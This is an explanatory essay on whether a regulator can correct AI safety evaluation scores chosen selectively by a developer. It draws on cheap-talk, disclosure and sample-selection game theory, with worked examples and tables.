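# Can a regulator correct for a safety evaluation chosen by a biased developer?

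## The problem, and two simpler cases with known answers

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests how the model behaves, for instance how often it refuses dangerous requests, and usually produces a score. Developers run many of these tests on their own models and send results to regulators, who use them to decide how freely people may use the model. Scores vary between runs of the same test even when the model has not changed, so a developer that repeats a test can choose which result to send without stating anything false.

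Economists have studied problems like this since around 1980, under names such as strategic communication and verifiable disclosure. In these problems, an informed party (the sender) has a stake in a decision that a less informed party (the receiver) will make. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as an example. The receiver may know that the sender leans towards good news, perhaps even by how much, and can discount the news accordingly. Whether discounting is enough depends on what the receiver knows and what the sender can prove.

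### Ten runs and one reported score

Suppose a developer runs the same safety test ten times. The test gives scores from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. The ten scores are 80, 81, 83, 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90 and 92. The developer sends the regulator only the 92. That score is real and appears in the log of that run, but the regulator does not see the other nine.

The regulator wants to know the model's true safety, θ, which here means the average score the model would get if the test were repeated endlessly. (The economics papers call θ the "state".) A run is one execution of the test, and its score equals θ plus noise, which is variation due to chance, such as which answers the model sampled or how a grader read a borderline case. In this example the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two runs in three score within 4 points of θ. The average of the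 ten scores above is 85.6, which is the developer's own best guess at θ.

The regulator must turn what it learns into a decision. For simplicity, let that decision be a level of trust on the same 0 to 100 scale. The regulator wants it to equal the model's true safety, and the developer wants it somewhat higher. The preference gap, Δ, is the distance between their preferred decisions when both know the same facts. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) defines each side's loss as the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wanted. With a gap of 5 points, a developer whose model stands at 86 would like the regulator to treat it as a 91. If the model stood at 40, the developer would want it treated as a 45, not a 91, perhaps because an accident would hurt the developer too. The two sides therefore partly agree, which matters a good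 deal below.

A selection rule is the rule the developer uses to pick which of its runs to report. Examples include "send the highest", "send the first", and "send the one closest to the average of all ten".

A regulator that reasons correctly starts with some beliefs about true safety and updates them according to how likely each possible value was to produce the report it received. This is Bayesian updating, and it needs the selection rule, which is how the developer chose the run to report. Suppose the regulator thinks true safety is equally likely to be 92 or 86, and the developer reports 92. If the developer picked its run at random, the report favours a true safety of 92 by about 3 to 1, since runs land near the true value more often than they land six points above it. If the developer sent the best of ten runs, the same report favours 86 by about 89 to 1. A model whose true safety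 is 92 scores above 92 on half its runs, so the chance that the nine other runs all fell below 92 is only 1 in 512. For a model at 86, that chance is more than half.

### What a "known bias" leaves unknown

When people say that a regulator knows the developer's bias, they may mean that it knows the developer's preferences (the direction and size of the gap Δ), the selection rule, or the number of runs, n, from which the developer chose.

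A regulator can't infer the number of runs from the developer's preferences alone. A developer that wants its model to look five points safer than it is might have three runs or three hundred, and the best of three hundred overstates the model's true safety by much more than the best of three.

Even when everybody knows that there were ten runs, the developer's preferences alone don't determine its selection rule, which also depends on how the regulator treats the reported score. In the earlier example with ten scores and a gap of 5 points, the developer estimates its model at 85.6 and wants a decision of 90.6. If the regulator takes scores at face value, the developer does best by reporting the 90, because the 92 would overshoot. If the regulator subtracts six points from any reported score, the developer reports the 92, which becomes an 86, the closest it can get to 90.6.

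The right correction thus depends on the selection rule, and the selection rule depends on the correction the developer expects. Game theory handles this circularity with the concept of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does its best given the other's. In the version that applies here, the regulator's beliefs must also follow, by Bayesian updating, from the rule the developer actually uses. In *Signaling Games*, a survey of this literature, Sobel (2007) says these beliefs must accurately reflect the pattern of play. In an equilibrium, the regulator can know the selection rule without having watched the developer apply it, because it can work out from the developer's preferences what the developer would do.

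That reasoning is strong, but it depends on knowing several inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the preference gap, the number of runs and the distribution of the noise are all common knowledge. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about the number of results in a laboratory experiment, which they say they do to control what their subjects believe. They add that in many real settings the sender may know that number while the receiver does not.

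It helps to know the answers to two easier problems before considering the ten runs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models where the sender can say anything and models where the sender may withhold information but cannot lie.

### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the developer sends no test log, only the statement "our model stands at 91." Economists call this cheap talk because the regulator cannot check the statement and making it costs the developer nothing.

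Knowing the exact size of the bias doesn't help the regulator here. If the regulator knew the gap was 5 points and subtracted 5 from every claim, the developer would add 10 to the true score, 5 to cancel the subtraction and 5 to get the decision it wants. Whatever the regulator subtracts, the developer adds that amount plus 5, so no fixed subtraction works. On a scale that stops at 100, the claims pile up at the top and can't be used to distinguish between models.

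Some communication can survive all the same, as long as it is vague. The standard account comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect cuts the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

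The usual worked case takes true safety to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, gives both sides the squared losses described above, and lets the developer know θ exactly. When the regulator hears which interval θ lies in, its best decision is the interval's midpoint. Now consider a developer whose true safety, t, falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals. It must be indifferent between the two messages, or the boundary would be somewhere else. It wants a decision of t + Δ, so that value has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has width w and the upper one width w′, the midpoints are t − w/2 and t + w′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (w′ − w)/4. Setting this equal to t + Δ gives

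w′ = w + 4Δ.

Each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the preference gap.

With a gap of 0.05, or five points on the 100-point scale, each interval is 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three intervals have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 when w is 0.133. Four would have widths adding up to 4w + 1.2, which exceeds 1 even when w is zero, so the developer can send at most three distinguishable messages. In points, "low" covers 0 to 13.3, "middle" covers 13.3 to 46.7, and "high" covers 46.7 to 100. The regulator responds with decisions of 6.7, 30 and 73.3, respectively.

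The developer tells the truth because the available messages are coarse. A developer whose model stands at 40 would like a decision of 45. Saying "middle" leads to a decision of 30, which is 15 points too low, and saying "high" leads to 73.3, which is about 28 points too high, so it truthfully says "middle". If a finer set of messages included one that led to a decision of 45, this developer would use it, as would developers with models near 40, until the message stopped meaning what it was supposed to mean. The vagueness is also awkwardly placed, because the favourable message covers more than half the scale.

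We compare cases by the remaining variance, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of θ after it has made the best use of what it received. With no message, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. Within an interval of width w it is w²/12, and weighting the three intervals by how often θ falls in them gives about 0.016. In general, m messages are possible when 2m(m − 1)Δ is less than 1, and the remaining variance is then 1/(12m²) + Δ²(m² − 1)/3. For a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 0.0308. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports the same figure for this case. The table below applies the formula to several gaps. Its last column gives the square root of the remaining variance in points on the 100-point scale.

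| Preference gap | Most messages possible | Remaining variance | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 17.6 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 28.9 |

The developer can communicate more to the regulator when their preferences are closer, as Crawford and Sobel showed in general. But the regulator's error is much larger than the disagreement that causes it. If the developer wants only one point more than the regulator would grant, the regulator's typical error is nearly six points.

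The developer's lean does not raise the regulator's average level of trust across models, because the regulator's decision is correct on average within each interval. The lean also hurts the developer. Blume and colleagues note that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus the square of the bias. With a gap of 0.05, the developer's expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting θ exactly and the regulator believed it.

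The figures in the table describe the most informative equilibrium. There is also always an equilibrium, which Sobel's survey calls babbling, in which the developer's messages carry no information and the regulator ignores them. The limit on the number of messages applies when the developer sends a single message and it arrives exactly as sent. Blume and colleagues found that a slightly unreliable channel can leave the regulator slightly less uncertain. With a bias of 0.1 and an error in one message out of 126, three messages become possible instead of two, and the remaining variance falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

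The result depends on the two sides partly agreeing. Sobel points out that if every type of sender prefers a higher decision to a lower one whatever the truth, cheap talk conveys nothing, because every type sends whichever message earns the highest decision. A developer that wants approval whether or not its model is safe is in that position.

### Evidence that the developer can show in full

Now suppose the developer has evidence that it cannot falsify, but can choose how much of it to show. The prediction is then reversed, and under the right conditions, even a developer that wants the highest possible decision regardless of the truth shows all its evidence.

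*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with a box of apples. The box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he announces that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

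The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose many developers each have ten runs and can prove the results of all ten. Their average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator at first treats a silent developer as an average one, with a score of 50. Every developer above 50 then does better by showing its results. Those still silent score between 0 and 50 and average 25, so the regulator lowers the score it assumes for them to 25. Every developer above 25 then does better by disclosing too, and the assumed score falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible results has nothing to lose by staying silent.

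The same thing happens when developers are only slightly biased. Suppose they want a decision five points above the truth. In any group that stays silent, the members with better results than the group's average receive a decision below their own level, though they want one slightly above it. They too do better by disclosing their results, so the members with the best results leave the silent group first.

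Milgrom proved the result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The salesman can always show everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A Bayesian buyer's beliefs must also be right on average. If his opinion is never too low, it can never be too high either, so he acts exactly as if he had seen all the data.

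In the ten-run example, the regulator therefore sees all ten scores and averages them to get 85.6. A single run has a variance of 16 (the square of 4), so the average of ten independent runs has a variance of 1.6. If the regulator began with little idea of the model's safety, its typical error is about 1.3 points. The preference gap does not affect this error, so the regulator does not need to know how far the developer leans, only in which direction.

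Results this strong rest on a list of conditions, and the developer in the running example fails some of them.

A seller's silence is a sign of poor quality only if the seller cannot lie, and if showing and checking the evidence take no money or effort. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. If a buyer needs years of training to understand a doctor's research record, the doctor's silence about it is no sign that the record is poor.

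The regulator must also know that the evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. If they thought he might not have, his silence would have an innocent explanation. Milgrom's version requires even more. He points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell whenever something is missing. He wrote that a promising extension would make the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but he did not pursue it.

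The two sides must also agree about what counts as good news. Sobel states the result for evidence that can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better, where every sender wants to appear higher on the scale. He notes that in more general settings, senders who can prove what they know do not necessarily disclose everything. A safety score easily satisfies this condition, but a report on several hazards might not.

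The last condition is that the regulator must assume the worst when a developer discloses nothing. Grossman stresses that buyers can do this without any experience of the particular seller, by asking who would gain from saying nothing. This helps a regulator facing a new kind of model with no track record, but it depends entirely on the regulator's willingness to draw such a harsh conclusion.

### Between the two cases

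A developer that picks one true result out of ten fits neither case. Its score is verifiable, unlike a cheap-talk claim. But the regulator does not see the other nine results, and because it asked for only one score, it cannot infer anything from their absence. Farina and colleagues distinguish concealment from selection. If the receiver can accept all the evidence the sender holds, the sender can only conceal evidence, and the receiver can tell when some is missing. If the receiver can accept only some of it, the sender can submit the full amount allowed and still choose which pieces to include.

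Milgrom also analysed a version of this. If the buyer can take in only k of the N observations, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable and the buyer assumes that every unseen observation is no better than the worst one shown. In the ten-run example, k is 1. Milgrom's salesman always wants to sell more, whereas the developer here wants a decision only somewhat above the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues worked out what a sender like this developer does with a single true result.

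The developer cannot invent a score, so the escalation seen in cheap talk has a limit. If it expects the regulator to subtract six points, it can only look through its ten runs for a higher score, rather than add six to the one it has. Once it has sent the highest, it cannot raise its report any further. A stable correction is therefore possible, which it was not for unverifiable claims.

Unraveling doesn't fully solve the problem either. A second developer might get nine scores of 91 and one of 92 from its ten runs. Its model is very probably safer than the one whose scores ran from 80 to 92, and it would show all ten scores if it could. But if it can report only one score, the best it can report is 92, the same as the first developer.

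## How the regulator subtracts the distortion from one chosen run

The regulator has to treat these two developers alike because each sends it only a 92. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that a rational regulator in this position should subtract a fixed number of points from any score it receives, and calculated how large that number must be when the developer anticipates the subtraction.

Their analysis adds to the running example the assumption that the regulator has no idea how safe the model is before the report arrives. All values of θ are then equally likely, on a scale without ends, which statisticians call a diffuse prior. A real regulator would know something, and a scale that stops at 100 can't quite have this property, but the assumption keeps the algebra short. The developer may know more than its runs show, for instance from its own research, but it can send only a single score.

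### Each side's best reply

Suppose the regulator knows that the developer sends the highest of its ten runs. The selection shift, β, is the average difference between the score reported under a selection rule and the model's true safety. If every run came out three points higher, the highest would be three points higher too, so this rule has the same β for a model at 40 as for one at 86. Haghtalab and colleagues call such rules translation invariant. Sending the first run is also translation invariant, but sending the run closest to 80 isn't, because its β depends on the model's true safety.

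With squared losses, the regulator's best decision is the average value of θ given the report. For a fixed θ, the reported score x averages θ + β. With a diffuse prior the reasoning also runs backwards, and for a fixed x, θ averages x − β. (When no value of θ starts out more likely than another, a six-point distance between report and truth is equally probable whichever of the two one holds fixed.) So the regulator's best reply is

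decision = x − β.

Now take the developer, which expects the regulator to subtract β. It wants a decision of θ + Δ. It may not know θ exactly, so write e for its best estimate, which is 85.6 in the ten-run example. Its expected loss from reporting x is (x − β − e − Δ)², plus a term for its own uncertainty about θ that no choice of run can change. It therefore wants x as close as possible to e + Δ + β. In other words, it sets a target some distance above its estimate and sends the run nearest to the target. That distance is the offset, r, and the developer's best reply is

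r = Δ + β.

In the score the developer wants to report, the β cancels the regulator's subtraction and the Δ moves the decision to where the developer wants it. A developer making unverifiable claims could report exactly that score, but this one must report the nearest score it has from an actual run.

Neither side could do better with a more complicated strategy. If the regulator subtracts a constant, the developer does best by selecting a run with a target score in mind. The regulator, in turn, does best by subtracting a constant from the score whenever the developer's selection rule is translation-invariant.

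### The equilibrium condition

In equilibrium, the β that the regulator subtracts must be the shift that the developer's offset really produces. Writing β(r) for the shift that goes with offset r, the two replies fit together when

r − β(r) = Δ.

This is Theorem 3 in the May 2022 text of the paper, which Haghtalab and colleagues revised in July 2024. The left-hand side is how far the chosen run falls short of the developer's target on average. A developer that aims 11 points above its estimate and sends runs that average 6 points above it has a shortfall of 5. The condition requires this shortfall to equal the preference gap, as expected, because the regulator's decision is right on average and a developer that wants Δ more than the right decision must therefore fall short by Δ.

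A solution always exists if the noise has a finite average size. If the developer aims very far above its estimate, even its highest run falls far short, and the shortfall grows without limit as the target rises. If it aims very far below, every run lies above the target and the shortfall is very negative. As the target rises, the shortfall can jump, because the developer switches from a lower run to a higher one when the target passes the halfway point between them. But each switch raises the reported score, so the shortfall only jumps downwards. It therefore cannot skip a value as it rises from very negative to very positive, and must equal Δ at some target.

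### Ten runs

The ten-run example, with 4-point noise and a 5-point gap, is easier to follow if we start with a naive regulator and let the developer and the regulator adjust in turn.

If the regulator subtracts nothing, the developer aims 5 points above its estimate. One of its ten runs is usually near that target, and the run it sends is on average between four and five points above true safety. Once the regulator subtracts that amount, the developer aims more than nine points above its estimate. It rarely has a run that high, so it nearly always sends its highest one, and the average shift rises to about 6.1 points. After another round, the shift reaches 6.15 points and stays there. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, which here is 6.15 points, so no selection rule can produce a larger average shift.

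The offset in equilibrium is therefore about 11.15 points. The developer almost always sends its highest-scoring run. It would send the second-highest only if the midpoint between its top two scores was more than 11.15 points above the average of all ten, which happens in fewer than one in 4,000 sets of ten runs.

When the regulator receives the 92, it subtracts 6.15 and gets 85.8. The likely error in this figure depends on the spread of the highest of ten scores. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the average and spread of the highest of n draws from a bell curve, for any n from 2 to 100 million. For ten draws, the standard deviation is 0.586 times that of a single draw, so the regulator's estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

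The amount the regulator should subtract depends heavily on the number of runs. The next table shows this amount for a developer that always sends its best run, with the same 4-point noise.

| Number of runs | Average height of the best run (standard deviations) | Points to subtract | A reported 92 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 89.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
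| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 84.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 82.0 |

The corrected figure of 85.8 is very close to the developer's own estimate of 85.6, partly by luck. The developer's best score happened to be 6.4 points above its average, close to the typical gap of 6.15. The second developer, with nine scores of 91 and one of 92, has an average of 91.1. It also reports 92, so the regulator corrects its score to 85.8 too, more than five points below that average. The correction is right on average over many sets of ten runs but can be badly wrong for a particular set.

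### Why the developer keeps selecting

On average, the developer gains nothing by choosing the run. When the model's true safety is θ, the reported score averages θ + 6.15, and the regulator subtracts 6.15, so the decision averages θ. This holds at every level of true safety, whereas in cheap talk the decision is right on average only across each interval.

Even so, the developer cannot afford to stop. Suppose the regulator expects a shift of β and the developer uses a rule whose actual shift is β′. Then the developer's expected loss has two parts:

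expected loss = V + (β′ − β − Δ)².

V is the variance of the distance between the reported score and true safety. Haghtalab and colleagues call this part information loss. It measures how imprecise the report remains after the regulator removes the average shift. They call the second part the persuasion temptation. The developer can reduce it to zero by choosing β′ = β + Δ, so the developer always wants to exceed the β the regulator expects by Δ.

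In equilibrium the regulator subtracts the right amount, so β′ equals β and the second part is Δ². For the ten-run developer, V is about 5.5 and Δ² is 25, for a total of 30.5. If the developer instead sent the run closest to its average without the regulator knowing, V would fall to about 2, because such runs are more precise. But the regulator would still subtract 6.15 points, so the second part would rise to (0 − 6.15 − 5)², or about 124. With the ten scores in the example, the developer would report 86 and receive a decision of 79.8, when it wanted 90.6.

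The regulator's loss is V, so it too would prefer the more precise report. Both sides would be better off if the developer could bind itself in advance to sending a typical run. Without a binding commitment, a promise to send one isn't credible. If the regulator believed the promise, it would stop subtracting the distortion, and the developer would then do best by aiming five points high.

The theory predicts a definite shift rather than an endless escalation because choosing more extreme runs makes the report less precise. If the persuasion temptation were the only part of the loss, each side's reply to the other would increase the shift until the developer was using the most extreme rule available. But runs far from the centre are few and scattered, so a developer that insists on them sends a noisier report, and the regulator's resulting errors hurt both sides. How far the escalation goes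 depends on the size of the gap.

### Small gaps, large gaps and developers that always want more

If the two sides agree exactly, there is an equilibrium in which the developer sends the run closest to its own estimate and the regulator subtracts nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for noise that is symmetric and has a single peak, such as the bell curve. Even a small disagreement usually produces a shift much larger than the gap between the two sides.

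In equilibrium, the average shortfall between the developer's target and the run it sends must equal the preference gap, but the selection shift can be much larger. Near the centre of the distribution, the developer has plenty of runs, so it nearly hits any target it sets and the shortfall is tiny. To produce a shortfall as large as the gap, the target has to move out to where runs are scarce. Suppose a developer knows θ exactly and has ten runs with 4-point noise. If it aims 5 points above the truth, the run it sends is 4.55 points above on average, so the shortfall is 0.45. A preference gap of less than half a point can therefore support a selection shift of 4.55 points, about three quarters of the largest possible shift. With more runs, the target has to move further out, and Haghtalab and colleagues describe well-informed senders as choosing extreme outliers unless preferences match perfectly.

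When the gap is large, however, the developer sends its most extreme run. The shift can never exceed 6.15 points in either direction, so the offset Δ + β must grow as Δ grows. Eventually the target lies beyond almost any score the developer could have, and the nearest run is the highest one. The size of the gap then no longer matters. A developer that wants 5 points more than the regulator would grant and one that wants 50 points more both send their highest run, and the regulator subtracts 6.15 from each. To correct a strongly biased developer's score, the regulator needs to know only that the gap is large, but it needs much better information about the number of runs and the noise.

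Milgrom's salesman is the limiting case. He always wants to sell more, so he has no target decision that he might overshoot, and the analysis has no equivalent of Δ. A developer in his position behaves exactly the same whether it has a little or a great deal to gain from a higher decision.

His argument works only if the runs are independent and a higher score is better news than a lower one. Milgrom formalizes the second condition as the monotone likelihood ratio property. For any two levels of safety, the probability of a score at the higher level, divided by its probability at the lower level, must rise as the score rises. The bell curve has this property. When the property holds, a higher score improves a buyer's opinion whatever the buyer believed before, unless the buyer was already certain.

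The buyer assumes that no unseen score is higher than the one shown, so the salesman benefits from reporting a higher score both because it is better and because it raises the ceiling on the unseen ones. He does best by reporting his highest score, which makes the buyer's assumption correct. Being vague doesn't help him, just as it didn't help the seller of apples. Milgrom did not show that this equilibrium is the only one.

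If the regulator has a diffuse prior and the noise follows a bell curve, assuming that the other nine runs scored below 92 gives the same correction of 6.15 points. The two models therefore agree about strongly biased developers. They differ when the bias is small, because Haghtalab and colleagues' sender then tends to choose extreme results but does not always choose the most extreme one.

### Two runs, and a correction that could go either way

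With only two runs, the equilibrium condition can be solved by hand. If the developer knows nothing about its model beyond the two scores, its estimate is their average. Any positive offset, however small, puts the developer's target above that average and therefore closer to the higher run, so the developer always chooses the higher run.

For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the higher of two runs lies 0.564σ above the truth on average, and the lower one lies 0.564σ below it. This leaves two possibilities:

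- If r is positive, β is 0.564σ, and the condition r − β = Δ gives r = Δ + 0.564σ. This is positive whenever Δ is, so the solution is valid for any developer that leans upwards.
- If r is negative, β is −0.564σ, and the condition gives r = Δ − 0.564σ. This is negative, as it has to be, whenever Δ is smaller than 0.564σ.

In the first solution, even a very small bias produces full selection. A developer that wants a hundredth of a point more than the regulator would grant sends the higher run every time, as does one that wants 50 points more.

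In the second solution, a developer that wants a higher decision sends its lower run, and the regulator adds points to it. Suppose the noise is 4 points, so that 0.564σ is 2.26, and the gap is 1 point. The developer's two scores are 84 and 88, so it estimates true safety at 86 and wants a decision of 87. If the regulator adds 2.26 to every report, sending the 88 leads to a decision of 90.3, which is more than three points too high. Sending the 84 leads to 86.3, which is less than a point too low. The developer therefore sends the 84, and because this is the lower run, the regulator is right to add points.

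If the regulator instead subtracts 2.26, the 88 leads to a decision of 85.7 and the 84 leads to 81.7. The developer sends the 88, and the regulator was right to subtract. (There is a third, unstable equilibrium in which the regulator adds exactly 1 point, the developer doesn't care which run it sends, and it sends the higher one a little over a quarter of the time.)

A regulator that knows the gap, the number of runs and the noise may therefore still not know whether to add or subtract. If the developer sends the lower run and the regulator subtracts, the decision ends up 4.5 points too low on average, although the two sides disagree by only one point. Neither side has a reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other, since the remaining variance is the same in both. The problem remains even when the two sides agree perfectly, because both equilibria still exist when Δ is zero.

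Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) say that the solution is unique when the noise is symmetric and has a single peak. The bell curve fits that description, so the two-run case is a counterexample, at least for a developer with no other knowledge. If the developer knows θ from some other source, the nearest run tends to fall on the side of its target that faces the truth, because more runs lie there. When the developer aims below the truth, the nearest run is therefore above the target on average, so the shortfall is negative and cannot equal the positive gap.

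This should probably not worry a regulator much. The reversed equilibrium disappears once the gap reaches 0.564σ, and a developer that always wants a higher decision would never take part in it, because under any fixed correction the higher run leads to the higher decision. Adding runs also shrinks the range of gaps that allow it. With three runs, the same kind of calculation leaves a reversed equilibrium only for gaps below about a hundredth of a standard deviation, or 0.04 points in this example. And a regulator that starts by taking scores at face value, then adjusts to what the developer does, ends up subtracting the distortion. But this last argument requires a history or a shared expectation, and knowing the developer's preferences does not by itself provide either.

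### When the regulator already knows something

The fixed subtraction depends on the diffuse prior. Suppose instead that the regulator has seen many similar models and expects this one to have a true safety of around 80, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer sends the best of ten runs, as before. The regulator should combine the corrected score with its earlier belief, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If we treat the distribution of the best score as a bell curve, which is roughly right, the corrected score gets about 82% of the weight.

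For a reported score of 92, the regulator then decides on 84.8 rather than 85.8, a deduction of 7.2 points. For a reported 80, it decides on about 75, a deduction of only about 5. The deduction has to vary with the score because the regulator should be more sceptical of a surprisingly good result than of a surprisingly bad one.

The decision is also no longer right on average for each model. A model whose true safety is 92 gets an average decision of about 89.8, and one whose true safety is 70 gets about 71.8. These errors cancel out across all the models the regulator expects to see, but a developer with an unusually safe model gets too little credit on average, even if the regulator reasons perfectly.

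The developer's best reply also changes. Each extra point on the reported score now moves the decision by only 0.82 points, so the developer must aim further above its estimate to get the decision it wants, and this offset grows with the estimate. With a gap of 5 points, it would aim about 12 points above an estimate of 80 and more than 14 points above an estimate of 90. Because the offset is not constant, r − β = Δ no longer describes the equilibrium.

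*Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, defines translation invariance in a way that allows for an informative prior. If all the scores and the prior belief rise by three points, the report must rise by three points too. But a regulator's prior belief doesn't change when a developer's scores happen to come out high, so a rule can satisfy this definition without justifying a fixed subtraction.

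Dropping the diffuse prior changes less for a strongly biased developer. It cannot reach its target with or without that prior, so it still sends its best run, and only the regulator's calculation becomes more complicated. Milgrom's result does not depend on the diffuse prior, because a higher score is better news whatever the buyer believed beforehand. The simple formula is least reliable for a developer with a small gap, whose choice of run depends on exactly how the regulator converts each score into a decision.

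## How much information is left after the correction

Subtracting the right number of points removes the average error but not the scatter. In the ten-run example, the remaining variance is about 5.5, compared with 16 for a single run picked at random. The developer's selection has therefore helped the regulator, even though the developer chose the run in its own interest. But Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that whether the best of several results is more informative than a random one depends on the shape of the noise.

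Suppose that the developer sends its highest score, as a strongly biased developer does in equilibrium, and that the regulator knows both the number of runs and the distribution of the noise. To compare different shapes, take noise for which one random run has a variance of 1. (Multiplying by 16 gives the figures for the running example.)

### A chosen run against a random one

Let F(x) be the probability that the noise in one run is at most x. The highest of n runs has noise of at most x only if all n do, which has probability F(x) to the power n. Raising F to a power always moves the distribution upwards and may also make it narrower or wider. The regulator can correct for the upward move but not for the change in width.

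Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a model whose true safety score is either 92 or 86, and it will accept a 10% chance of approving the model if the score is 86. Each run's result varies around the true score in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the regulator receives one random run, it has to set its approval threshold at 91.1, and it wrongly rejects a model with a true score of 92 41% of the time. If it receives the best of ten runs, it has to raise the threshold to 95.2, but it wrongly rejects that model only about 10% of the time.

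If the noise instead has an exponential shape with the same standard deviation, no run can fall more than 4 points below true safety, most land slightly below it, and a few land far above. The regulator then wrongly rejects the safer model 55% of the time with one random run and 62% of the time with the best of ten. The developer selects the run in the same way as in the previous example, and the regulator corrects for it equally well.

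The table shows the remaining variance for four shapes of noise, with the effective number of runs in brackets. The effective number is how many randomly chosen runs the regulator would have to average to be left with the same variance. Logistic noise looks much like a bell curve but has thicker tails, and Gumbel noise has a longer tail above than below.

| What the regulator sees | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | As n grows without limit |
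|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, normal noise (bell curve) | 1 (1) | 0.34 (2.9) | 0.18 (5.4) | 0 |
| Best run, logistic noise | 1 (1) | 0.53 (1.9) | 0.50 (2.0) | 0.50 (2) |
| Best run, Gumbel noise | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Best run, exponential noise | 1 (1) | 1.55 (0.65) | 1.63 (0.61) | 1.64 (0.61) |
| Average of all n runs | 1 (1) | 0.10 (10) | 0.01 (100) | 0 |

With normal noise, the corrected best of ten runs gives almost as much information as three random runs, so a regulator that could have only one score should prefer the best score to a random one. But about 70% of the information in the ten runs never reaches the regulator, and with a hundred runs the loss is about 95%. In the running example, going from ten runs to a hundred reduces the regulator's typical error from 2.3 points to 1.7. If the regulator saw every run, its typical error would fall from 1.3 points to 0.4.

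The exponential row has a simple explanation. Line up ten exponential scores from lowest to highest. The distance from the floor to the lowest score averages 1/10 of a standard deviation, the distance from there to the next averages 1/9, and so on up to the last distance, between the second-highest and the highest, which averages a full standard deviation. These distances are independent, and each has a variance equal to the square of its average. The variance of the highest score is therefore

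1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which is 1.55 for ten runs. Each extra run adds another small term, so the regulator's error grows with the number of runs, although it never passes π²/6, or about 1.64.

### Why the upper tail decides it

Di Tillio and colleagues' condition involves the function −log F(x), which falls towards zero as x rises. Choosing the best of n runs multiplies this function by n. Taking another logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition, so the developer's selection raises the whole curve of log(−log F(x)) against x by log n.

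Gumbel noise is the distribution for which this curve is a straight line, since F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Raising a sloping straight line is the same as shifting it sideways, so the best of n runs has the same distribution as a single run, only log n higher. Once the regulator subtracts log n, it has as much information as a random run would have given it.

For normal noise, the curve bends downwards, getting steeper to the right. Any two percentiles of the best score, such as the 10th and the 90th, sit at two fixed heights on the plot. When selection lifts the curve, it crosses those heights further to the right, where it is steeper, so the two percentiles are closer together. The exponential curve flattens out to the right, so lifting it moves the percentiles further apart.

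A function is logconcave if its logarithm bends downwards and logconvex if its logarithm bends upwards. Di Tillio and colleagues prove in their first theorem that more runs help the regulator if −log F is logconcave and harm it if −log F is logconvex. Only Gumbel noise satisfies both conditions, so only with Gumbel noise does selection never matter. The theorem holds for any prior and extends well beyond squared losses. It covers a wide class of decisions, including approval or rejection, in which a more trusting choice harms the regulator when the model is unsafe and benefits it when the model is safe.

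The condition amounts to comparing the upper tail of the noise with Gumbel's, because the developer's best run comes from that part of the noise. If the noise has the thinner tail, the highest scores are close together and the regulator can predict fairly well how far the best one is above the truth. If it has the thicker tail, the best score could be slightly or far above the truth.

Some common noise distributions fit neither condition. One is Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and an exponential tail on each side. Its remaining variance is about 0.72 for the best of two runs and 0.71 for the best of three, but rises to 0.77 for the best of ten and tends to 0.82 as the number of runs grows. An earlier paper also called *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) showed that in such cases the effect depends on what the evaluator would have done without evidence.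 Thick tails harm an evaluator that would otherwise have rejected, because it needs a convincingly high score to approve and selection makes high scores less convincing. Thin-tailed noise, such as noise spread evenly over a fixed range, can harm an evaluator that would otherwise have approved, because it relies on very low scores to identify a bad model and a developer that sends its best run seldom sends a very low score.

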